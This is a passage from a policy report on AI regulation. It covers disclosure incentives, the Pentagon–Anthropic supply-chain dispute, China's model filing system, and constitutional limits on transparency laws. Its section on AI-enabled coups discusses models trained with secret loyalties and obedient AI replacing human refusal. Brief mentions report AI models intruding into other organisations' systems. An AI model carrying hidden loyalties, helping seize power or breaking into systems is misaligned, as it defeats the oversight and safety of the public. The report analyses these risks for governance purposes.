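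Levy and Spiller concluded that very different kinds of regulation can work if three safeguards exist: limits on the regulator's discretion, obstacles to changing those limits, and institutions that enforce both. Which safeguards a country can build depends on its legislature, courts, civil service and customs. In the United Kingdom, for example, one party usually controls both the government and Parliament, so a new government can easily repeal a statute. The British system therefore relied on licences, which the regulator couldn't simply rewrite against the company's wishes and which courts would enforce.

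In the 1960s Jamaica set up an American-style commission with wide discretion over telephone prices, but without the court doctrines that stop American commissions from setting prices too low. The commission held prices down, investment suffered, and in 1975 the government took over the telephone company. Jamaica privatised the company again in the late 1980s under a licence that guaranteed investors a return, and investment recovered.

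Levy and Spiller studied only five countries and measured success mainly by private investment, not by how well companies treated the public. Their study is therefore evidence about restraining governments more than about compelling companies. They also conclude that where institutions are weak, a government may be able to reassure companies only by adopting rigid rules. This is a problem for AI, because rigid rules about it soon go out of date.

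AI developers can move a model abroad far more easily than a telephone company can move its cables, but disclosure exposes them to a similar problem. Once a company has told the state about a weakness, it can't take the information back, and a later government may use it in ways the earlier one promised not to.

### When central bank reform worked

In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and colleagues (2008) examined a different reform, central bank independence. Many countries have made their central banks legally independent because politicians are tempted to allow inflation for short-term gain. Acemoglu and colleagues predicted that this reform would help most where politicians face moderate constraints. Politicians who face very few constraints can ignore the new law, and where constraints are already strong, policy is usually reasonable before the reform, so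 there is less to improve.

The data broadly fitted the prediction. Inflation fell most clearly after reform in countries with intermediate constraints. Zimbabwe, where little constrained the president, strengthened its central bank's legal position in 1995 and later suffered hyperinflation. In the countries where reform reduced inflation, government spending tended to rise afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose one way of buying support turn to another. The evidence isn't conclusive, because governments choose when to reform and may change other policies at the same time.

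The prediction about weak constraints applies quite directly to AI, since a statute that protects an AI regulator from ministers won't help much if ministers can ignore statutes. The prediction about strong constraints doesn't carry over to disclosure duties. Good courts may keep a government from printing too much money, but they don't make a developer test its models, so a disclosure duty could still achieve a lot even where courts are excellent.

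The seesaw effect matters when designing an AI regulator, because even if the legislature carefully limits the regulator's discretion, a government with a grudge against a developer can still use tax, trade or procurement against it.

### Why fear makes reports less candid

The most useful parts of an incident report are often the most embarrassing ones. Suppose that a developer faces a $1 million penalty for concealing an incident and a 50% chance of paying it, so that concealment has an expected cost of $500,000. Suppose also that an honest report could give a hostile official a pretext for measures that would cost the developer $2 billion. Concealment becomes cheaper once the chance of that happening exceeds

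500,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.025%,

or one in 4,000. I invented these probabilities, but the size of the loss is realistic. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures against it, if fully enforced, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The calculation leaves out the risk that the same official would discover the concealment and use that instead.

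A frightened developer can disclose less without lying. It can have lawyers write its reports, search less thoroughly for problems or keep its doubts out of written records. A regulator would struggle to prove any of this.

American aviation officials found one way to reduce the fear. In 1975 the FAA began to collect pilots' reports of dangerous mistakes, but many pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976 and removes names from the reports. The FAA agreed not to use the reports against the people who sent them, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. This would work less well for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that officials could often identify the developer from an anonymous report.

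California may forward the incident reports it receives under SB 53 to federal authorities, so a candid report to the state could reach an administration that dislikes the company.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented accusation that a government punished an AI developer concerns Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

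On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

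The Pentagon then issued the formal label under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each in a different court, and the two courts disagreed.

#### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still have won by proving it would have acted the same way without the speech.

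Lin found strong evidence of motive. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same restrictions and given it a high security clearance. In the government's records, nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The Pentagon official Emil Michael wrote in the four-page memo justifying the label that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the date on his memo, Michael told Amodei in writing that "we are very close here" on a possible contract.

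Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Michael's main worry was that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic told the court that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. A meeting might have resolved this worry. Lin ruled that the statute gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim against the president's order and stressed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

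Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a research group that supports Trump's policies, objected to the ruling. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But he agrees with her that a government can't end judicial review simply by invoking national security.

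#### The Washington ruling

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the label under the second statute by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon considered necessary. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it".

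Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

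The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and the two rulings can coexist because they apply different statutes. But the courts responded differently to the fear that Anthropic might tamper with its models. By the time Lin ruled in California, the government had retreated to arguing that Anthropic might hide changes in a new model before delivering it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests every model before using it, while the Washington majority found a similar fear reasonable.

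In practice the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it can't impose the wider ban. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

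#### What developers may learn from it

The Pentagon acted against a company that had refused its terms and publicly criticised it, not one that had filed a safety report. But two details would worry a developer's lawyers. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited an incident in which Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had promptly worked with it on a fix. In Washington, the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe their safeguards publicly, which gives governments similar material.

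There is little evidence yet on whether developers have become less candid. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate. In April, however, the Washington judges found that Anthropic had not shown that its speech was chilled during the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic also later disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. But a company already fighting the government in court isn't typical, and a smaller developer might say less without anyone outside noticing.

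Other companies have made weaker accusations. In July 2025, the social network X, which xAI had bought that March, called a French criminal investigation of its algorithm "politically-motivated". OpenAI has complained that California singled it out. Neither complaint has anything like the evidence in Anthropic's case, and a company under investigation has an obvious reason to complain.

### The case for giving supervisors discretion

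Some writers want governments to have more discretion over developers. Wills, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes a system modelled on bank supervision. Besides checking whether a bank has followed a list of rules, bank supervisors read internal documents, question staff at every level, look at new products before launch and ask for changes when something worries them.

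Under his proposal, a law would forbid companies from training models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports and could ask for more, or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

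Discretion would let supervisors respond to dangers that legislators hadn't foreseen. They could start with informal advice and become stricter only if a company ignored it. Companies would also have a reason to be open if openness earned them lighter treatment. This would address several weaknesses of SB 53. After the Medicare intrusion, for example, a supervisor could have asked OpenAI for its logs without first deciding whether the event met the definition of a critical safety incident.

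Wills admits that so much discretion strains the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. Companies may also find it hard to know how to comply. He thinks careful design and good staff can keep these dangers under control.

The Anthropic case makes the danger look more serious than it might have in calmer times. Hegseth used a statute with a fairly narrow definition and several required steps, so Lin could identify where he had exceeded the definition or skipped a step. If a supervisor could delay any release that seemed risky, a judge would have much less to check. Since *Slaughter*, the president could probably also remove the head of a federal AI supervisor for refusing to punish a company he disliked.

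An official who unfairly demands documents wastes a company's time and may expose its secrets, but one who unfairly blocks a model can ruin the company. A legislature could therefore give supervisors broad powers to demand information while defining much more narrowly when they may stop a release.

### What safeguards cost in speed

The usual remedies for arbitrary decisions are written reasons, a hearing, an appeal and review by a court. These all take time, and a dangerous model may cause harm before they are complete.

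Written reasons require the least work. An official who has good grounds for an order can usually set them out in a day or two, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. Reasons also let a court compare how the official treated different companies. Bank supervisors sometimes examine the same matter at several banks at once, and doing this with AI developers would make it harder to single one out.

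Court review is slower, as the dates in Anthropic's two cases show:

| Event | Days after Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| California court suspends the measures | 17 |
| Washington court refuses to suspend the label | 30 |
| California court gives its ruling | 171 |
| Washington court gives its ruling | 200 |
| Government opposes a rehearing in Washington | 254 |

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the dates of the two Washington decisions, and Foretek gives the date of the government's filing. Although the Washington court had agreed to move quickly, six or seven months is a long time in an industry where a developer may release several models a year. But both courts decided within about a month whether the measures would apply in the meantime, and for an AI regulator this early decision may matter more than the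 final one.

Appeals don't have to stop an authority from acting quickly, because a law can keep an urgent order in force during an appeal unless a judge suspends it. The developer is then delayed needlessly if the order was wrong, and the public is left at risk if a judge suspends an order that was right. If every appeal suspended the order automatically, a rich developer could appeal every order just to gain time.

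A hearing before the decision is harder to fit in. Lin used the Supreme Court's test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs what the company stands to lose, how likely a mistake is without a hearing, and how much a hearing would burden the government. An authority that finds agents attacking outside computers should be able to stop them at once and hear the developer a few days later. A fine for a report that was late last year can wait for a hearing. The Pentagon's case was closer to that of the late report. The Pentagon had let Anthropic keep its restrictions for two years and gave itself six months to stop using Claude, so it could have taken a week to check whether its main fear was technically possible.

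The Washington majority, by contrast, considered the missing steps harmless because taking them would not have changed Hegseth's decision, according to the account of Anthropic's petition in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If courts often reason this way, a right to be heard will protect companies least when officials have already made up their minds.

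### Hadfield's argument for building institutions first

Most debates about AI law concern what developers should have to do. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments also need new *legal infrastructure*, meaning the rules, institutions and processes that create and implement other rules. She proposes registers of frontier models, a way to register and identify AI agents, and markets in which private companies compete to provide regulatory services.

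She argues for a model register because states can regulate only what they can see. Governments register companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices, but most of what they know about frontier models comes from what developers choose to tell them. In 2023 she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models before offering them in a country. The developer would tell the government, in confidence, how large the model is, what data it was trained on, how it was tested and what risks the developer knows about. Registration wouldn't depend on passing a test. By running the register, officials would learn about the technology before anyone had to decide what the rules should be.

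Businesses that buy access to a model would help the regulator enforce registration, because they would face penalties if they didn't check that the model was registered, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work. A developer that refused to register would therefore lose customers. The regulator could also quickly stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

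New York's disclosure statement is a modest step in this direction, but it doesn't cover the model's size, data or tests, and buyers don't have to check it.

The register would make the rule of law more important. Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off by forbidding its customers to deal with it, and Lin struck down the ban because no statute allowed it. An official who could suspend a registration would have a lawful way to do much the same thing in a day. Hadfield wants registrations suspended for significant risks. A legislature that adopted her plan could write those risks into the statute, require officials to give reasons for each suspension, and have the suspension lapse after a week or two unless a judge agreed to extend it.

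## Do these instruments work where courts do not constrain the government?

A judge who can end an unfair suspension protects a developer only if the government obeys judges. China has a strong administration, but its courts answer to the Communist Party. Many poorer countries have the opposite problem, with fairly independent courts but too few officials to check what a foreign developer tells them. In a democracy, the executive may remove or ignore the people who are supposed to restrain it.

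### China's filing system

China has required companies to file information about some algorithms since March 2022 and extended the duty to generative AI services in August 2023. The rules apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) write in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that in practice this means every AI service open to the public, including chatbots and image generators. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the system.

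Companies in China may face three procedures. The best account of how they work is Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article based on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through them. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a commercial guide, describes the newer split between filing a model and registering an application.

| Procedure | Who goes through it | What officials do |
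|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of public-facing algorithms, including recommendation systems | Receive a self-assessment; largely a formality |
| Large-model filing | Companies that build, fine-tune or host their own public model | Read the documents and test the model before launch |
| Application registration | Companies whose product directly uses a model that has already completed filing | Mostly keep a record |

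For a large-model filing, the company hands over its own test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. It also gives officials accounts on the unreleased model. If the model's answers don't satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials care most about what the model says on forbidden subjects.

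Since November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) has barred companies from using a data source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". The national standard also requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, so a model can pass even if one sampled answer in ten breaks the rules. A pass rate like this makes sense for offensive language, but a single useful answer to a request for weapons instructions may be enough to cause a disaster.

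The public sees very little of this. From time to time the CAC posts a document listing each approved algorithm's name, type, owner, product, purpose and filing number, but it doesn't publish failures. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and reapply. This also means that a company stuck in the process for a year has no formal refusal to challenge.

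Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argued that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. For public chatbots, the interviews support Sheehan. The text of the rules is less clear, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the rounds of consultation and testing.

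Companies have strong reasons to comply. App stores ask for a filing number, and officials can take down an unfiled service. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the founder of one AI chat service, Alien Chat, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated. Shenzhen also offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. By 30 June 2026, the CAC had reported 988 completed filings, up from 190 filed models in August 2024, and 598 registrations.

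Chinese officials can test a model before release and keep it off the market, which no American state can do. The interviews suggest that developers retrain their models to pass the tests.

The system does much less about severe risks. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), the generative AI rules apply to public services and exclude internal research and use. Both of OpenAI's 2026 intrusions began inside the company, so similar rules would probably not have applied to the models involved. The system also doesn't cover AI agents, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The government's revised safety framework of September 2025 lists agents as a risk, but the government has not since issued binding rules on them.

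*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is more hopeful, and suggests that China could extend its pre-release assessments to more severe threats. There is already a legal basis for this. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reports that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. Chinese officials also already have the access that British and American testers must negotiate for. But an official who checks chatbots for forbidden opinions may not be able to tell whether a model could help design a pathogen. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify even the technical details companies submit now.

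### Who falsifies the readings?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the filing system makes Chinese AI safer. Pollution control offers better evidence on how disclosure works in China, because researchers can compare official figures with readings that local officials don't control.

Chinese city governments used to collect their own air quality data, and their leaders' careers depended partly on the results. During its "war on pollution", the central government replaced their reporting with automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing. Cities made the change on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used this to make 654 comparisons of readings just before and after a city's change. There is no reason for pollution to rise on the day a new monitor starts, so a sudden jump in the readings indicates that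 the old figures were too low.

Reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of fine dust, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution (0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 26%). Online searches for masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that false data had kept some people from protecting themselves.

City officials could still lower an automated monitor's readings by spraying water near it, so in 2016 the central government gave the upkeep of nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms that it chose and paid. This arrangement resembles the reformed audits in Gujarat. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities then began to do business with whichever firm ran their monitors. The chance that a city had given its firm some other contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%.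 The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

After such a contract, the monitors reported cleaner air while satellites detected no change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the deals undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions against polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitor. The estimate is rough because satellite readings are imprecise and cities chose when to sign contracts. But it shows a gap in the Gujarat remedy, since a monitoring firm can be independent of the people it checks when the government hires it and still want other work from them later. AI auditors that also sell consulting or security services to developers could have the same conflict of interest.

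### Public and private complaints

China also publishes hourly emissions data for its largest industrial polluters. In 2019, more than a third of these plants broke the limits at some point, even though regulators and the public could see the violations.

In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested whether complaints would help. They randomly divided all 24,620 monitored plants into three groups and followed them from May to December 2020. When a plant in one group broke a limit, a volunteer complained about it on Weibo, a social media platform, and tagged the local regulator. For a much larger group, volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the plant, and they made no complaints about the rest.

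On a given day, about 0.94% of the plants without complaints were breaking a limit. Private complaints reduced this rate by about 24% and public ones by about 62%. Public complaints also cut the concentration of sulphur dioxide in emissions by 12.2%. The two kinds of complaint had essentially the same wording, and neither contained new information for the regulator about the violation, so public complaints probably had a larger effect because other people could see them.

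A second experiment supports this. The researchers paid to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. Regulators were 40% more likely to reply to those posts and about 65% more likely to document an inspection. Threatening to take the matter to a higher level of government had no measurable effect. Local officials told the researchers that their superiors wanted economic growth, which favoured lax enforcement, but that protests could end a career. A complaint that strangers were sharing looked like an early sign of a protest.

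This is unusually strong evidence that publicity can change what companies do, because machines measured the outcome and the researchers found no sign that plants had tampered with the machines. It also qualifies Lindstedt and Naurin's finding that openness reduces corruption only where people can punish officials, since here the fear of unrest partly took the place of elections.

However, the central government had set the pollution limits, published the data and ordered local agencies to answer complaints. It wanted cleaner air, and the volunteers helped it find out where local officials were failing. The experiment does not show that citizens could use the same channels against the central government. The central government can also withdraw information when it likes. Until 2024, the public could search nearly all government contracts since 2015 in an official database. The database now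 shows only the last three years, so researchers could no longer use it to repeat Fisman and colleagues' study.

Chinese AI regulation gives citizens less evidence they can use than pollution control does. The volunteers could point to a reading above a legal limit, but someone who suspects that a chatbot is dangerous can find only its name, purpose and filing number. The filing rules apply to companies, so they don't reveal what the government does with AI. A regulator that makes chatbots conform to "core socialist values" has changed developers' conduct, but partly to control what citizens can read.

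### States with few officials

A country with independent courts may still lack anyone who can test an AI model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by Chinese researchers, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had laws or institutions but were weaker at testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment covers what governments have set up, so a country could score well without ever catching a developer in a false statement.

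Poorer countries also have little say in rules made elsewhere. The UN trade and development agency's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance.

These countries' strongest leverage is access to customers. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. xAI restricted the feature within days, and both countries restored access after receiving assurances. The two middle-income countries could put pressure on a foreign developer without inspecting its model, but British, European and Californian authorities were pressing xAI at the same time, so it's hard to say how much the blocks contributed.

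Nigeria had a similar dispute with Meta. In April 2025 a tribunal upheld a $220 million penalty over WhatsApp's treatment of users and their data. Meta had warned in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but both stayed. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, though, and the same threat might work on a country with one million. Meta's social media business also depends on having users in the country. A frontier developer that earns most of its money from American businesses would lose less by leaving.

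Courts can sometimes make up for a weak regulator. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, an identity project that Sam Altman co-founded, to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. A civil society group brought the case. The judges could ask whether the company had obtained valid consent and assessed the risks before collecting the data, which didn't require them to understand the technology in detail.

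In all three disputes, either the people affected could see the problem or the company's conduct was easy to establish. Blocks and lawsuits help much less against a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet or an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Even Australia, a rich country, learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI wrote to it. Blocking also does little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

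A small state could get more from its few officials by relying on other governments' work. For example, it could require developers to send it a copy of every incident report they file in Brussels or California that concerns its citizens or computers. Even a weak administration could enforce this rule, because an official can check whether the copy arrived without judging its contents. But the state would then depend on what regulators there chose to ask.

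### When the government is the user

So far, this report has considered whether the state can control the danger from a company. The state can also use a powerful model itself, for surveillance, policing or war. The authority that would normally enforce the rules then has a reason not to enforce them.

Most AI laws leave out national security uses. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, lets its parties exempt national security activities.

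These exemptions are reasonable, because publishing a military system's weaknesses would help an enemy, and a California agency should not supervise the Pentagon. But they mean that the laws apply least to the customer that could do the most harm with a model.

Secrecy weakens the courts as well. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law by five votes to four because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. Someone selected for surveillance by a secret AI system would have the same difficulty.

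The United States has relied on inspectors general to fill part of this gap. They investigate waste, fraud and abuse from inside government departments and report to both the department and Congress. Their position often lets them read classified files that journalists and ordinary judges never see. An inspector general at the Pentagon could ask how officers use an AI model, whether anyone checks its recommendations and who switched off a safeguard.

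On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, including the Pentagon's. The law allowed this only after he gave Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She still refused to reinstate them, reasoning that the president could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

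The inspectors therefore won the legal argument but were not reinstated. The notice rule was supposed to give Congress time to object, so it was useful only if Congress was willing to use that time. A stronger rule allowing dismissal only for misconduct would be legally doubtful after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Congress might argue that inspectors general exercise no executive power because they mostly investigate and recommend, but they also issue subpoenas and work inside executive departments.

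### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the worst outcome of such a failure in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The group could be inside a government, company or army.

The argument starts from the premise that anyone who takes power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working. Enough refusals can stop the attempt. If AI systems could do those jobs, human refusal would matter less.

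Suppose an unlawful order needs ten people to carry it out, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. All ten obey only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). If obedient AI systems replace nine of them, the order succeeds 70% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real refusals aren't independent, since one officer's refusal can encourage others. That makes the loss of human participants more serious, because an officer who refused would have no colleagues left to encourage.

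Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would raise the risk. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train a model with a secret loyalty, which would persist as the model spread through the government or helped build its successors. Or a small group could have access to much better AI for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design than anyone else.

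The safeguards they propose depend on different people:

| Safeguard | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Train models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power | Developers, including when a government customer objects |
| Audit models for secret loyalties | Auditors with deep access to the model and its training |
| Share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions | Whoever controls the model |
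| Buy military AI from more than one supplier | The defence department, or a legislature that makes it |
| Stop any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup | The executive and the armed forces |

Most of these safeguards depend on the same checks on the government that would be failing. A president who ignores the law on dismissing inspectors could also ignore a rule on how many suppliers the army uses. Congress could order audits of the military's AI models, but the executive would control the auditors' access and security clearances.

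The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, after the company refused to drop its last two restrictions on military use, shows that private safeguards are also vulnerable to government pressure. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon was planning a coup, and a military has ordinary reasons not to want a supplier deciding how it operates. But a developer that trained its model to refuse certain government orders could expect similar treatment, and other suppliers may be willing to sell models without such restrictions.

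Davidson and colleagues' best answer is that governments and companies should adopt the safeguards early, while nobody knows who would be in a position to seize power and most people would benefit from ruling it out. This argument is less persuasive to a leader already in office, who may expect to be the one in that position. But it still applies to legislators, officers and rival companies, who all stand to lose if someone else seizes power.

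Early action also works better for some safeguards than for others. A president can stop obeying a rule overnight, but replacing a model that officials across the government already use, or rebuilding an army's systems around a single supplier, would take much longer, and many people would notice. These arrangements can't stop a determined executive with enough time, because it could eventually train its own model. They could still give a court, a legislature or the public some warning, and require more people to cooperate while some might still refuse.

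## Can a rule survive opposition from courts and other governments?

A court can suspend a disclosure duty, Congress can override a state's version, and a foreign government can threaten tariffs if an authority enforces it. Even while a duty is in force, doubt about its survival may make it less effective, because companies spend less on preparing for a rule they expect to be removed.

Suppose that a monitoring system costs a developer $10 million and would spare it $3 million a year in expected penalties. Over five years the system saves $15 million, so it is worth building. If there is a 30% chance each year that a court or Congress will end the law, the expected saving (in millions of dollars) falls to

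3 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.24) ≈ 8.3,

and the developer does better to wait. These figures are invented, but companies do react to such news. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other states, suspended a California law on climate risk reports, SB 261. The first reports were due six weeks later. Legal advice in Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements* told companies that they "may pause publication efforts".

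Doubts about a law matter less when the law is easy to obey. The developer xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data, but OpenAI and Anthropic posted the required summaries without suing, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Their summaries were quite general, especially OpenAI's.

### Can a government make a company speak?

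The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people, and it limits laws that force them to speak as well as laws that silence them. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) describe three standards that courts use to judge disclosure duties:

| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
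| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review (1985) | Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

Commercial speech, in the narrowest sense, is an offer to sell something. Courts often extend the term to information about an actual or possible sale, but they disagree about how far. Whether a disclosure law survives a court challenge depends heavily on how broadly the judge defines commercial speech.

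California lost an important case over a disclosure law in September 2024. The law, AB 587, made large social media companies tell the Attorney General twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and several other kinds of content. A lower court had upheld the duty under the *Zauderer* precedent because it only required companies to report policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, where Judge Milan Smith wrote that the law forced companies to reveal their opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

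California argued that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith replied by asking, "transparency into what?" He reasoned that if any fact that might interest a customer counted as commercial speech, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed, since California could have informed users in less intrusive ways, such as having companies say whether they moderated a category without having to define it. The court left open whether a state may require a company to publish its terms of service and describe how it enforces them.

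#### The suit over training data

xAI's suit tests the same doctrine on an AI law. AB 2013 requires a public summary covering twelve topics, such as where the training data came from and whether they include copyrighted material. xAI argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. Someone who wants medical answers, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had produced more evidence.

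The trade secrets claim failed at this stage because xAI described the industry in general terms and didn't show what was special about its own data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. A better-documented claim might succeed. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the law existed, and Sokhansanj points out that a company has a stronger claim if it had no warning that it would have to disclose. SB 53 is less vulnerable to such claims because it lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

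The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of the company's case. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

#### Facts and predictions

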